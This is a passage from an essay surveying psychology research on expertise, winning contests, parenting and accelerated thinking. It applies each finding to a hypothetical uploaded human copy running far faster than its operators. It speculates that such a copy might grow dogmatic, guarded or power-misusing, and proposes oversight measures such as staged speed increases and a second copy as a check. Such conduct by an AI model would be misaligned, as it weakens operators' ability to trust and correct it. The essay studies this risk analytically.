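The leaders in the dictator games controlled other people's money but were no more capable than their followers. Many experts are more capable than the people around them but have no control over them. A neighbour who is an expert on roses, for example, can't make anyone follow her advice, and nobody's pay depends on her. If her expertise makes her bolder or less considerate, control over others can't be the cause.

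### French and Raven's five bases of power

The psychologists John French and Bertram Raven described five common bases of power in a chapter of *Studies in Social Power* (Cartwright, 1959). They used the older definition of power as the ability to influence someone, so a person who controls nothing that others want can still have power under their scheme.

| Base | Why the other person goes along | Example |
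|---|---|---|
| Reward | Expects to get something for it | A factory pays by the piece |
| Coercive | Expects punishment for refusing | A foreman can fire slow workers |
| Legitimate | Believes the request is rightful | A judge imposes a fine |
| Referent | Identifies with the person, or wants to be like them | A camper copies a group he admires |
| Expert | Believes the person knows more | A stranger follows a villager's directions |

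Reward and coercive power are forms of control in Emerson's and Tost's sense, but expert power can exist without such control. For example, a villager who has given a stranger directions has nothing left to withhold, and he may not care which road the stranger takes.

French and Raven expected some bases of power to depend more than others on people being watched. A worker who speeds up for fear of being fired can slow down when the foreman leaves, but a patient who thinks the doctor knows best takes the tablets at home. Likewise, an operator who believed the copy's warning about a fault would fix it even if the copy couldn't check.

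Expert power is fragile, though. The other person has to believe that the expert both knows the answer and is telling the truth. An operator might be sure that the copy knows the answer and still suspect it of lying. People also judge experts partly against their own knowledge, so an expert's influence over them should shrink as they learn more.

An expert's influence is also limited to their field. French and Raven mention famous physicists who had recently discovered, painfully, that their authority did not extend to international politics. French and Raven thought that giving advice outside one's field could even weaken one's influence within it.

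They distinguished expert power from the influence of a good argument. If the copy gives the operators a proof that they can check line by line, they accept the conclusion because of the proof, not the copy's reputation. If they can't follow the proof, they have to rely on the copy, so its expert power would be greatest on the subjects they understand least.

Ability can also bring legitimate power. French and Raven list intelligence, age and caste among the traits that a culture may treat as giving someone the right to direct others. If the operators thought the cleverest person should decide, the copy would gain authority without controlling anything, but it would lose that authority if they changed their minds.

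French and Raven were explaining why people obey, so their chapter contains little about how expert power changes the expert. Most of the evidence on that comes from research on how experts misjudge themselves and others.

### Forgetting what other people don't know

People who know an answer tend to overestimate how many others know it, an error psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) describes a 1989 experiment by Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber. Students who knew how some companies had performed in 1980 guessed what other students, who didn't know, had predicted. They earned money for accurate guesses but still couldn't fully set aside what they knew. Market forces cut the error by about half.

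In another study described there, people selling cars overestimated how much customers knew about cars, so they underestimated how much an ignorant customer would have paid.

This looks like the poor perspective-taking that some researchers have attributed to power. But Fiske's explanation, that powerful people don't need to attend to others, doesn't fit a car seller, who loses money by misjudging customers.

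Tullis and Feder (2022) found a more ordinary explanation in *The curse of knowledge when predicting others' knowledge*. How hard people find a question is a useful clue to how hard others will find it, but the clue becomes less useful as they study the subject. Participants relied on their own experience less as they studied, yet their estimates of what novices knew still got worse. Making them rely on it even less did not help. They seem to have misjudged novices because they lacked information about them, not because they didn't care.

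The curse of knowledge is therefore a mistake about what other people know, though it can look like arrogance. After a subjective year working on the bank's code, the copy might write notes that no operator could follow. It could reduce the problem by recording what confused it on the first day, or by asking the operators what they didn't understand.

### Claiming to know more than one does

Experts also overrate how well they can explain things. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, found that expertise made people more confident in their explanations, but that they were surprised by the gaps when they had to explain something in full. Better-educated people overrated themselves on subjects close to what they had formally studied, but judged themselves accurately on subjects they had picked up informally.

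Fisher and Keil attribute this to forgetting. A chemistry graduate may remember having understood how batteries work without noticing that they have forgotten most of the details. This is another error of knowledge, and trying to write the explanation down exposes it. If the copy forgot as the volunteer would, it would be very prone to this error, because after two weeks of outside time it would have lived 38 years since its first day's reading.

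Overclaiming, or claiming to know things that don't exist, is more like a power effect. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about personal finance and how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of them invented. People who considered themselves knowledgeable claimed to recognise more of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning participants that some terms were invented did not reduce the effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Impossible Knowledge* interprets this as a sign that people were mistaken rather than lying.

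The researchers also tested whether feeling like an expert makes people claim knowledge they don't have. As Bownds (2015) notes in *Overclaiming*, they gave some people an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one. Those who took the easy quiz were then more likely to claim familiarity with places that don't exist. Feeling more knowledgeable was enough to produce this effect, much as imagined power made people overconfident in Körner and colleagues' research.

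However, overclaiming stays within a field. The Association for Psychological Science gives the example of someone who feels expert about personal computers but not Renaissance art, and overclaims only about computers. The effects of power are supposed to spread further, so that remembering a time of being in charge makes a person more likely to do something about an annoying fan. If expertise worked like power, the computer expert should also become bolder about art, or readier to deal with the fan.

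A later paper, *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024), found that true experts were less likely to overclaim, while people who merely saw themselves as experts were more likely to. Actual expertise reduced overclaiming most among people who also thought of themselves as experts.

The copy could be most prone to overclaiming on its first morning, when it would be 1,000 times faster than anyone it had met but would know only what the volunteer knew. If it mistook speed for knowledge, it would feel like an expert without the protection an expert has against overclaiming. Years of study might make it more modest.

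### Expertise as permission to stop listening

Experts may also listen less because other people allow them to. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) argue in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* that social norms entitle experts to be fairly dogmatic. Roberto (2017), in *Closed-minded Experts*, quotes their example of a cancer seminar. A layperson there should listen with an open mind because he knows little, but nobody expects a cancer researcher, who has already done the learning, to consider every suggestion afresh.

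Ottati and colleagues reported that feeling more expert made people more closed-minded, and called this the earned dogmatism effect. Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field* describes one of their experiments, in which 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a difficult general knowledge test.

Robert Calin-Jageman, who had also tried to repeat the forehead experiment, published direct replications of this research in 2018. The effect appeared with only some of the methods for making people feel expert. An easy quiz changes how much people think they know, while imagining being the expert at a seminar also gives them a role, with rules about who talks and who listens. If the effect depends on the role, it is weak evidence that superior ability is enough to confer power.

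Of the errors experts make, closed-mindedness is the most like an effect of power, since researchers have also found that people who feel powerful discount advice. But the cancer researcher may be right to listen less, because she has probably heard most of the audience's suggestions before and knows why they fail. It would look more like an effect of power if she also stopped listening to people who know more than she does about other subjects.

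The copy would have a stronger excuse for dogmatism than any human expert, because it might anticipate, test and reject an operator's suggestion before the operator finished making it. But if the effect depends on what other people consider acceptable, the copy would become dogmatic only if it thought it had earned the right. It might never think so if its operators treated it as equipment.

### Winning a contest and then rolling dice

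Contests provide a closer test than expertise, because researchers can make a randomly chosen person feel superior without giving them control over anybody. In the best-known example, *Winning a competition predicts dishonest behavior* (Schurr and Ritov, 2016), pairs of students looked at a screen for 2.5 seconds and estimated how many objects it showed. The researchers told them that the better estimator would win a pair of earbuds, but chose the winners at random.

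Each student then joined a new partner for an apparently unrelated game. One of them rolled two dice under a cup, checked the total through a hole in the bottom and was supposed to take that many shekels from a packet of 12. The partner got the rest. Nobody else could see the dice, so it was easy to lie. Honest players would take 7 shekels on average.

Winners took 8.75 shekels on average, according to Pacific Standard's *Winners Become Cheaters*. Losers took about 6.5, and a separate group that had not competed took 7.13. Everyone who rolled controlled how much the partner got, so control could not explain why winners took more than losers.

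Other experiments in the series compared different kinds of success. Students who had won a lottery took only about 6 shekels. Students who believed they had met a target on a trivia quiz did not overclaim either. In another experiment, students who recalled winning a contest later inflated their dice scores, while students who recalled achieving a goal did not. People seemed to become dishonest after beating someone, but not after being lucky or meeting a goal.

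Schurr and Ritov proposed entitlement as the explanation. They asked 100 students to recall either winning a contest or achieving a goal, and those who recalled winning scored about 16% higher on a measure of entitlement. Dacher Keltner, one of the psychologists behind the approach-inhibition theory, offered another explanation in Scientific American's *How Winning Leads to Cheating*. He thought that people who establish that they rank above others feel more powerful, and so feel free to act selfishly.

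If the results were reliable, they would be a serious problem for the control view. They would also favour the rank view over the capability view, because passing a difficult quiz should make people feel capable, but only beating a rival is a sign of rank.

However, the groups were small. Of the 86 students in the main experiment, only 43 rolled the dice, because the others received what was left. The lottery winners' average was a full shekel below what honest players would expect. Few people lie to get less money, so this gap shows how far chance can move results in groups of this size.

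Colman, Pulford and colleagues (2022) point out other problems in *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* The group without a contest came from a separate study, so the researchers had not randomly assigned students between that group and the contest. The researchers also told a random half of the students that they had answered more than 10 of the quiz's 20 questions correctly, but the questions were hard, and a student who had guessed at nearly all of them might well have doubted this. If so, the experiment didn't show that success without a rival has no effect.

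Colman and colleagues then repeated the main experiment with 259 students and a proper control group, after registering their plans in advance. They picked winners at random without lying by pairing each student in the contest with one of two assistants, one who deliberately got everything wrong and one who got everything right. In a second experiment, 275 students tossed their own coins at home and reported how many of 10 tosses came up heads, with a chance of being paid £5 for each head.

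| | Honest average | Winners | Losers | No contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schurr and Ritov, shekels taken | 7 | 8.75 | about 6.5 | 7.13 |
| Colman and colleagues, pence taken | 175 | 213 | 204 | 203 |
| Colman and colleagues, heads reported | 5 | 5.73 | 5.68 | 5.88 |

Members of another group in the coin experiment had no contest and no partner who would lose money if they cheated. They reported an average of 5.31 heads. None of the differences between groups in either experiment was statistically significant.

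In the repeated dice experiment, winners took 21% more than honest players would have, close to the 25% in the original. But everyone else in the replication cheated too. Students who had not been in a contest took 16% more than the honest average. The original result depended on losers and controls being honest, and only 23 students in each of those groups rolled the dice.

The replication isn't perfect. Schurr and Ritov's students knew that the money they left would go to someone who hadn't played the dice game, and some may have felt that this person deserved less. But an effect that depended on this detail wouldn't help much in predicting how a fast mind would treat its operators.

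A more important limitation is that winning at estimating symbols may not make anyone feel superior. In the coin experiment, winners' self-confidence was slightly higher than everyone else's, but the difference wasn't significant, and they felt no more entitled. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a trivial win doesn't make people dishonest, but they can't rule out that a large and lasting superiority would.

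### Winners who give less

Beating someone may affect generosity more than honesty. In *The effect of contest participation and contest outcome on subsequent prosocial behavior*, Moyal and Ritov (2020) had people play a quiz-like game online, either against an opponent or alone, and again picked the winners at random. Then 357 people imagined having $10 to share with a stranger. Winners would have given away $2.37, losers $2.97 and people who had played alone $3.36.

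In a version with 369 people and a real dollar, winners gave 14 cents, losers 20 cents and people who had played alone 22 cents. Winners gave significantly less than people who had played alone, but the difference between winners and losers was not quite significant.

Winning by luck had no such effect. For another 363 people, chance rather than a contest decided who got a place in a prize draw. Those who got one gave $3.38 out of $10, and those who didn't gave $3.42. So the prize alone probably didn't make the contest winners less generous.

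This is the best evidence from the contest experiments that feeling superior can change people who have gained no control over anyone. It doesn't show which of the other two views is right, because beating an opponent makes a person feel capable and is also a sign of rank.

The effect depended on wording, however. In the last experiment, 440 people who had won or lost a contest learned about ten tedious translation questions. Some read that the questions were a stranger's job and that they could help. In this group, winners offered to answer 2.77 questions and losers 3.54. Others read that they shared the job with the stranger and had to divide it. In this group, winners took on 3.86 and losers 3.41, which was not a significant difference. If winning caused a general loss of concern for other people, winners should have taken on fewer questions under both wordings. Winning may instead make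 people feel that they have earned the right not to help.

Other research on winners is also inconsistent. In *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort in Repeated Competitions*, Necker and Paetzel (2022) had 379 people compete twice at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10. Participants reported their own scores, so they could cheat. Losers of the first round cheated more in the second, while winners tended to cheat less. This differs from stealing in an unrelated game, because cheating could help losers win the second round, which paid the winner €7.50 and the loser €2.50. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that winning generally frees people from moral rules.

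In *The effects of winning experience and gain/loss frames on lying decisions* (2026), winning made people lie more to avoid a loss but less to make a gain. The paper attributes this to a feeling of deserving what one has. The pattern doesn't look much like an effect of power. The approach-inhibition theory links power to pursuing rewards, so it would predict more lying for gains.

### Doctors and the control that comes with expertise

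Outside the laboratory, expertise often comes with control. A family doctor knows more about medicine than most patients and also decides who gets a prescription, a scan or a note for their employer. A patient who agrees with everything may trust the doctor's judgement or may just want the prescription. A doctor who interrupts may do so because she recognised the illness from the first sentence, or because the patient has no other doctor to see.

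Cartwright describes a study by Brim in which mothers were more likely to try a doctor's advice on how to treat their children if they attached more prestige to the role of doctor. A mother could ignore this advice at home without the doctor finding out, so the doctor's influence was closer to pure expert power than it is with a prescription. But Brim did not study how giving the advice affected doctors.

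Some people have expertise or control, but not both. A retired doctor has medical knowledge but can't prescribe anything, while an insurance clerk who approves operations has control over patients' treatment but may know little medicine. The control view predicts that the clerk will show more power effects than the doctor. Comparing clerks with retired doctors wouldn't establish whether this is correct, though, because the two groups also differ in age, training and much else.

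Following the same people as their control changes would be better. In Britain, for example, pharmacists can qualify to prescribe medicines. Researchers could record how they talk to patients before and after they gain this right. If they began to interrupt more or explain less, control would be a likely cause, since they learned most of what they know about medicines earlier. The researchers would need to compare them with pharmacists who took the same course but had not yet started prescribing, because the course itself adds some expertise.

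Cartwright quotes Campbell's informal account of a similar change, in which a researcher becomes the director of a research organisation. Campbell, writing about his own profession as if he were an anthropologist, described how the new director knows no more than he did the week before but now decides questions that matter a great deal to his colleagues.

In Campbell's account, when an expert gains control over other people, they notice the change before he does. They may take a casual remark as criticism, or remember a hopeful one as a promise, so he has to learn to watch what he says. His expertise alone had not made people treat him this way. Control makes this expert more careful, whereas the approach-inhibition theory predicts disinhibition. One man's observations can't show how common this is.

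### Why experts are an imperfect guide to a fast mind

Of the three views, the control view fits this evidence best, though partly because the other two fit it worse. Experts' errors in judging what they and others know mostly have ordinary explanations and stay within their field. The main result against the control view is the winners' lower generosity. The view would have stronger support if researchers had shown that giving experts control changes them in the expected way.

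Human experts may also be protected by their peers, which the copy would lack. A surgeon knows far more about surgery than her patients do, but she works with other surgeons who can tell when she is wrong. She probably compares herself with them more than with her patients, so she may rarely feel superior at work. Her modesty would then be poor evidence of how she would behave if she had no peers.

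Nobody the copy dealt with could keep up with it. The company could run a second copy at the same speed, but a copy of the same volunteer would have the same blind spots. A copy of someone else, preferably someone inclined to argue, would be a better check.

Experts also earn their position slowly, after years of failing exams and being corrected by people who know more, so they have time to get used to being consulted. The copy could be switched from ordinary speed to 1,000 times human speed between one thought and the next. In that respect it is more like the students who suddenly learned that they had won, although its advantage would be real and much larger.

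Although the copy would still need subjective months or years to learn a subject, it could become an expert overnight by its operators' clock. It would remember all its work, but nobody would have checked any of it.

The company could avoid the sudden change by raising the speed in steps. Ten doublings would take the copy from human speed to 1,024 times that speed. At each step, the operators could test how well the copy judged its own knowledge and how it responded to correction, while giving it no more control than before.

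## Adults and children: superior ability combined with control and care

The difference in ability between an adult and a small child is the largest that most people ever live with. A mother can plan next week's meals, read the label on a medicine bottle and often guess what her two-year-old will do next. Unlike a neighbour who just knows more about roses, she also decides what her child eats and where he goes.

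### What an adult's advantage consists of

An adult's advantage over a child has at least six parts, and the copy would have few of them.

| | Parent and toddler | Fast copy and operators |
|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | In almost everything | In how much it can think through in a given time |
| Control of food, money and movement | Nearly complete | None, and the operators control its electricity |
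| Legal authority | Yes, within limits | None |
| Affection | Usually strong | Perhaps none |
| Kinship | Usually | None, unless an operator is related to the volunteer |
| Duty of care | From law, custom and conscience | Only what the copy happens to feel |

In an ordinary family, all six occur together, so it is hard to tell what any one of them, including superior ability, does by itself. If a father talks over his daughter, he may already know what she is going to say, he may be used to nobody stopping him, or they may be late for school. His patience is just as hard to explain, because love and duty may keep him from showing any contempt that the difference in ability produces.

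As children grow up, their parents' advantage in ability can shrink before their parents' control does. A 17-year-old may be about as capable as her parents and still be under their legal authority, which in many countries ends on her 18th birthday. Researchers could record how parents talk to their children in the months before and after that birthday, when the child's legal status changes but her ability hardly does. Many 18-year-olds still live on their parents' income, which would complicate the comparison.

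Parents also have less control than they seem to. On Emerson's account, a child has power over a parent who badly wants something from the child. A mother can carry her son to bed but can't make him sleep, and in the middle of the night she may want that more than anything else. So it isn't absurd for an adult to feel outmatched by a toddler.

### The Parent Attribution Test

The psychologist Daphne Bugental spent more than two decades studying adults who feel this way. In her main tool, the Parent Attribution Test, people imagine looking after a neighbour's child for an afternoon that goes badly. As *The Baby Care Questionnaire* explains, they then rate possible reasons from 1 (not at all important) to 7 (very important). The test includes no question about whether they feel powerful.

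Some reasons concern the adult and some the child, and each kind includes things that person could and couldn't control. The adult could have chosen a different approach but couldn't help being ill. The child could have been less stubborn but couldn't help being tired. The scoring reverses the ratings for uncontrollable reasons, so that 7 becomes 1:

adult's control = average of the controllable ratings and (8 − the uncontrollable ratings)

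perceived balance of power = adult's control − child's control

The child's control is calculated the same way. If a woman gives her own approach a 6 and her own illness a 2, her control is 6. If she gives the child's stubbornness a 2 and his tiredness a 6, his control is 2, and the balance is 4 in her favour. A woman who gave the opposite ratings would score −4, meaning she thinks the child had more control than she did over how the afternoon went.

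Because the test is indirect, people can't easily give the answer that makes them look good. The imaginary child also helps, because a parent with an unusually difficult child might otherwise score low just for describing him accurately. The score seems fairly stable. *Little tyrants or just plain tired*, a study of 88 at-risk women, found no significant overall change between late pregnancy and early motherhood, though women with more stress or past trauma came to see children as more in control.

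However, the test does not distinguish a mother who thinks she could have handled the afternoon better from one who thinks she is a bad mother. Both may rate their own approach as very important, and the test counts both ratings as power. *Parental Attributions of Control for Child Behaviour and Their Relation to Discipline* cites research by Snarr and others in which parents who held themselves responsible for their children's bad behaviour were more likely to overreact and to use physical aggression. Some parents who score as having high power may therefore be harsh too.

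### How adults who feel powerless treat difficult children

In 1989, Bugental, Blue and Cruzcosa reported that physically abusive parents were more likely than other parents to see the child as having a lot of power and themselves as having little, even though the parent was the one able to injure the child. This perception might be a result of the abuse, because a parent whom the authorities have investigated has good reason to feel powerless. But *A Cognitive Approach to Child Abuse Prevention* (Bugental, Ellerson and colleagues, 2002) cites a later finding that women who felt powerless before their child was born were more likely to mistreat the child in infancy, so in their case the feeling came before the mistreatment.

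Bugental also ran experiments, several of which Hu (2007) describes in *Mothers' Perceptions of Power and the Use of Psychological Control*. In a 1993 experiment, mothers tried to teach a computer game to a child who seemed either responsive or unresponsive. Mothers with low perceived power had faster heart rates and stronger skin responses, both signs of bodily arousal, and reported more negative thoughts about the session. The difference was clearest when the child seemed unresponsive.

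In a 1999 experiment, women taught children in a situation where it was unclear how much control the women had. The women who felt they had little power used more punitive force when telling children they had done badly. Bugental and Lewis reviewed this kind of behaviour the same year, and Tost cites their work in discussing people who hold structural power but feel powerless.

In Bugental's explanation, an adult who expects to lose power struggles with children feels threatened and watches for signs of one. When a child doesn't answer, the adult assumes defiance, though the child could be tired or shy, then becomes upset and tries to regain control by force. The child's reaction can make things worse. According to a Grantome summary of Bugental's research grant, children may avoid such an adult to protect themselves, and the adult can easily mistake this for more defiance.

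Parents can feel controlled by a child without thinking the child hostile, though. *Dynamic regulatory processes among child welfare parents* found a correlation of only 0.22 between how much parents said their child controlled them and how harsh and critical they said the child was towards them, so many must have felt one without the other.

Approach-inhibition theory predicts that people who feel powerless will hold back, but the people it describes usually lack control too. Bugental's adults are frightened but able to act on their fear, so these results don't necessarily contradict the theory. Hu notes that such adults can underreact as well as overreact. Some may give in to a child who frightens them and others may hit the child, and a study that reported only the average could miss both responses.

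Other researchers have found a similar pattern in directive behavior, such as repeatedly choosing a child's toy, which is far milder than abuse. *Parental perceived control over caregiving and its relationship to parent-infant interaction* (2004) observed 66 working mothers and fathers playing with their one-year-olds at home. Fathers with low perceived control were more directive than other fathers, whether or not they considered their baby difficult. Among mothers with low perceived control, those who considered their baby difficult were more directive.

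Hu herself studied 257 mothers of three- and four-year-olds, 223 of whom took part again about two years later. At both times, mothers with low perceived power reported more psychological control, such as making a child feel guilty or withdrawing affection. But low perceived power did not predict an increase in psychological control once Hu accounted for how much the mothers had used at the start. Feeling powerless may help lead mothers to use psychological control early on, or the two may occur together without one causing the other.

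### Two attempts to change how mothers feel

Bugental and colleagues tested the explanation by trying to change it. They randomly assigned 96 families at moderate risk of child abuse to one of three groups, and 73 mothers finished the programme. One group got only information about local services. Another got about 17 home visits over a year, covering parenting, social support and managing anger.

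The third group got the same visits, but each visit was meant to start with a recent problem. If a mother thought her baby cried because he was angry with her, the visitor kept asking for other reasons until she suggested one that blamed nobody, such as the wrong formula. The mother then chose something to try and reported on it at the next visit.

By the end of the first year, 26% of the mothers without visits (about five) had physically abused their babies, compared with 23% of those with ordinary visits (about six) and 4% of those who had also discussed problems (about one). The most common kinds of abuse were shaking the baby and hitting, or trying to hit, the baby with an object. The programme made the most difference for babies born early or in slightly poorer condition. About one of the nine mothers of such babies in the problem-solving group used harsh methods, compared with seven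 of the 12 in the other two groups.

The mothers reported their own behaviour and knew that the law required the visitors to report abuse, so some may have hidden it. But mothers with ordinary visits had the same reason to hide it, and their reported rate was much higher.

Bugental and Schwartz (2009) repeated the comparison between the two kinds of visit in *A Cognitive Approach to Child Mistreatment Prevention Among Medically At-Risk Infants*. Among the 102 mothers who finished, 21% of those who discussed problems had used corporal punishment such as spanking, compared with 35% of the others. Abuse was too rare to compare, at 4% and 5%.

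The programme seems to have helped, but it is less clear that it did so by making mothers feel more powerful. In the first trial, mothers in the problem-solving group came to put more weight on causes they could control, but this change did not significantly explain why they were less harsh. A fall in depression was a somewhat better explanation.

The researchers also had mothers draw themselves and their babies, on the theory that people draw a threatening child larger. In the first trial, mothers in the problem-solving group drew the baby's head smaller than other mothers did (2.05 cm against 2.79 cm), but the heads in their self-portraits did not differ significantly in size. In the second trial, they drew themselves larger than other mothers did, but their drawings of the babies did not differ in size. Bugental and Schwartz say the larger self-portraits repeat the earlier result, but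 the first trial had found no such difference.

### Control in the hands of people who doubt themselves

Similar results from offices suggest that doubting one's own ability may be part of the problem. The Psychologist describes research by Fast and Chen, who surveyed 90 people and found that aggression was especially common among those who had power at work and constantly worried about what others thought of them. A second study, of 98 people, again linked aggression to power combined with self-doubt.

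The copy is in nearly the opposite position, since it has little control over anyone and would have few reasons to doubt that it could do its job. If Bugental, and Fast and Chen, are right, superior ability might make a mind less coercive because it would have less need to prove itself.

The operators are more like Bugental's parents. They hold nearly all the control, but the copy may have an answer ready before they finish a sentence. If the copy stopped responding for a minute, an operator who felt outmatched might assume it was plotting and cut its running time. The copy might then become guarded, which would look like further evidence of a plot. The operators could avoid some of this by looking for a harmless explanation first, as the visitors taught the mothers to do.

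The copy's position could also change. *New power in the hands of the chronically powerless can be toxic* (Fradera, 2016) describes research on sexual aggression suggesting that people who usually feel powerless may be especially likely to misuse power when they suddenly get it. It is uncertain how far this applies to other behaviour, but a copy that had spent subjective decades under command, then found that its operators could not manage without it, would be in a similar position.

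### Adults who are not the child's parents

In a 1990 study that Hu describes, Bugental, Blue and Lewis watched mothers with their own and other people's children. Mothers with low perceived power showed more sadness and annoyance towards difficult children than towards easy ones, whether or not the child was theirs. This suggests that the strains of family life don't explain their harsh reactions. As these mothers got to know somebody else's child, they became more annoyed if the child was difficult and less negative if the child was easy.

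The reaction also occurs with puppies. In *Caregiver attributions are not just for children*, Sims, Chin and colleagues found that people who thought children had more control than they themselves did over bad afternoons also had more negative feelings during a brief meeting with a puppy. A puppy is far less capable than an adult and has almost no legal rights, so the result fits a general expectation of losing control better than a problem with parenthood.

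Adults without a strong tie to a child don't necessarily treat the child badly. In an older role-play experiment, 180 undergraduates responded to a recording of a child, and they tended to return the child's acceptance or rejection in kind. Although they were much more capable than the child, the child's manner affected theirs. If the copy reacted similarly, it would be more polite to operators who were polite to it.

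Kinship may still affect the risk of maltreatment. In a group of at-risk children in North Carolina, those living with a father figure who was not their biological father were about twice as likely to be the subject of a maltreatment report after he moved in as children who lived with their biological father or had no father figure. The new partner is more capable than the child and has much of the control, but he has less shared history with the child. Families with a new partner also differ in other ways, such as having recently been through a separation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of not being kin.

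Teachers have a narrower authority, mostly limited to school, and staff in a children's home have daily control and a professional duty without kinship. Both choose the work and train for it, which would make them hard to compare with parents. An older sister is a more useful comparison. She may be far more capable than her four-year-old brother but have no right to give him orders until her parents leave her in charge. Researchers could compare how she treats him on evenings when she is in charge and evenings when a parent is home. Her ability and affection would be the same on both, so if she became bossier or stopped listening when in charge, the authority her parents gave her would be a likely cause.

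### Communal and exchange orientations

Even people with the same amount of control use it differently. Psychologists distinguish a communal orientation, in which people help because someone needs it and expect nothing back, from an exchange orientation, in which they expect something comparable in return. For example, a neighbour with an exchange orientation who drives you to hospital expects you to help him later, perhaps when he needs to move a sofa.

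Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh tested how power affects communal and exchange-oriented people in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001). They expected communal people to associate power with responsibility and exchange-oriented people to associate it with self-interest. One of their three studies used words related to power, and the other two used cues in the room. In one of the room studies, students sat in either a professor's leather chair or an ordinary chair, then divided some tedious questionnaires between themselves and another participant, who was supposedly late. In the professor's chair, communal students took on more of the work, and exchange-oriented students left more of it for the other person.

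This fits Sabey's comparison of power with caffeine and Tost's suggestion that feeling powerful can make people feel responsible. It could also help explain why Zhu and colleagues found almost no average effect of power on helping.

But cues as subtle as a leather chair may not have made anyone feel powerful. The researchers also measured people's orientation rather than assigning it, so something else about communal people could explain the difference.

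Similarly, research on couples found that partners who were in charge during an argument were worse at judging what the other was thinking and feeling, but mainly if they were self-focused. What powerful people feel responsible for may matter too. In Overbeck and Park's experiments, it affected how well they told their subordinates apart. A manager who answers for her staff's welfare has more reason to learn about each of them than one who answers only for output.

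If orientation matters this much, the company should consider how a volunteer treats people who can do nothing for him. This is an imperfect guide, because people can be communal at home and exchange-oriented at work. A devoted father might do anything for his children but keep a careful count of the hours his employer owes him, and the company would be his employer once it had copied him.

### Where the comparison with parents breaks down

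Millions of parents have nearly complete control over someone much less capable and spend years looking after them. So neither a very large gap in ability nor control has to produce contempt. Children who trust their parents also tend to accept even firm discipline as well meant, so control doesn't have to produce resentment either.

But parents usually love their children, and the copy might feel nothing for its operators. The company could test how much affection matters by making the volunteer's sister one of the operators. The copy would remember growing up with her, though she would seem just as slow as the other operators. If it was patient with her and short with her colleagues, its patience would come from affection rather than from its superior ability.

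Children also benefit from adult instincts that operators would not trigger. Babies have large eyes and round faces, which many adults find appealing, and their crying is hard to ignore. A tired 50-year-old operator who takes what feels to the copy like three hours to answer a question has none of these features. He might seem to the copy more like the unresponsive child in Bugental's experiments than like a baby. However, the copy would remember being equally slow itself, which might make it more forgiving.

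The direction of control also differs. A closer family comparison might be a woman caring for her father, who has dementia but still owns the house they live in. She is much more capable than he is, but he could tell her to leave. Her behavior would still be a doubtful guide to how a mind without her affection and sense of duty would behave.

Finally, children grow up. A parent who spends a month teaching a girl to tie her shoes expects never to have to do it again, and within a few years she will be able to correct the parent's spelling. Operators can learn too, but they can't catch up, because training doesn't make them think faster. If an operator took a week-long course to understand the copy better, 19 years would pass for the copy.

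## What fast thinking and long waits do to people

Although experts and parents can do things the people around them can't, no person thinks hundreds of times faster than another. But psychologists have sped up people's thinking a little and measured how they felt afterwards, and some of the results look like effects of power.

### Speeding up people's thoughts

The psychologist Emily Pronin led much of this research. In *Manic thinking* (2006), she and Daniel Wegner had people read cheerful or depressing statements at a fast or slow pace. The people who read at the fast pace were in a better mood whichever statements they read. They also felt more powerful, creative and energetic, and thought more highly of themselves.

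*Psychological Effects of Thought Acceleration* (Pronin, Jacobs and Wegner, 2008) describes six more experiments. In one, 33 students read aloud a story about an ordinary day at college as it appeared on a screen letter by letter. Fast readers saw a new letter every 40 milliseconds, about twice students' normal reading speed, with a gap of about a third of a second between lines. Slow readers saw one every 170 milliseconds, about half the normal speed, with a gap of four seconds between lines.

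The fast readers' score for positive mood rose from 3.63 to 4.59, while the slow readers' score fell from 4.28 to 3.70. Boredom may explain some of that fall, since at those speeds the 86 lines would take nearly 15 minutes to read in the slow version and about two and a half minutes in the fast one. But boredom can't explain why the fast readers' mood improved.

In another experiment, 73 students narrated a silent clip of the 1950s comedy *I Love Lucy*. Those who watched it at eight times normal speed were in a better mood (2.43 out of 5) than those who watched it at normal speed (1.88).

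Jesse Chandler and Pronin then studied behaviour in *Fast Thought Speed Induces Risk Taking* (2012). The Association for Psychological Science's *Think Fast! Take Risks!* describes how people read trivia aloud at a fast or slow pace, then pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned five cents but made the balloon more likely to burst, and people lost the money from any balloon that burst. Fast readers pumped more and burst more balloons. In a second experiment, people who watched videos with faster cuts said they were more likely to do risky things in the next six months, such as having unprotected sex or leaving work until the last minute.

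Good mood and boldness are also the best-supported effects of power, but fast thinking could produce them without giving people power. Coffee, for example, makes people cheerful and quick-thinking without giving them control over others.

### Whether fast thinkers felt powerful

In four of their six experiments, Pronin and colleagues measured felt power by asking students to rate, from 1 to 5, how strong, powerful and determined they felt.

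| What the fast group did | Students | Felt power, slow group | Felt power, fast group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote down every idea, good or bad | 79 | 2.39 | 2.85 |
| Read 63 ideas while others read 7 | 77 | 2.73 | 2.98 |
| Could reuse ideas they had heard on tape | 66 | 2.73 | 3.10 |
| Solved easier word puzzles | 26 | 2.25 | 2.84 |

The fast group felt more powerful in every experiment, but the difference was statistically significant only in those with 79 and 66 students. The measure also has little to do with other people. Someone can feel strong and determined after a run without believing they could get anyone to do anything, and the Personal Sense of Power scale measures that belief.

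Fast thinking raised grandiosity more consistently than it raised ordinary self-esteem. The fast group scored higher in both experiments that used a grandiosity scale, which had items such as "omnipotent" and "larger than life". In two experiments, judges who listened to recordings of the students' plans for making money also found the fast group more grandiose. Pronin and colleagues found mixed results for self-esteem, and fast readers had lower self-esteem in the experiment with the college story.

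Students in the fast groups were also harder to interrupt. After reading ideas quickly, 71% kept talking when the experimenter told them their time was up, compared with 39% of the slow group. Among students who had heard ideas on tape, 42% of the fast group and 9% of the slow group kept talking. This looks like the disinhibition that researchers associate with power, but the fast groups also had more to say. The fast readers had just read nine times as many ideas as the slow readers, and the fast group in the tape experiment was free to repeat everything on the tape.

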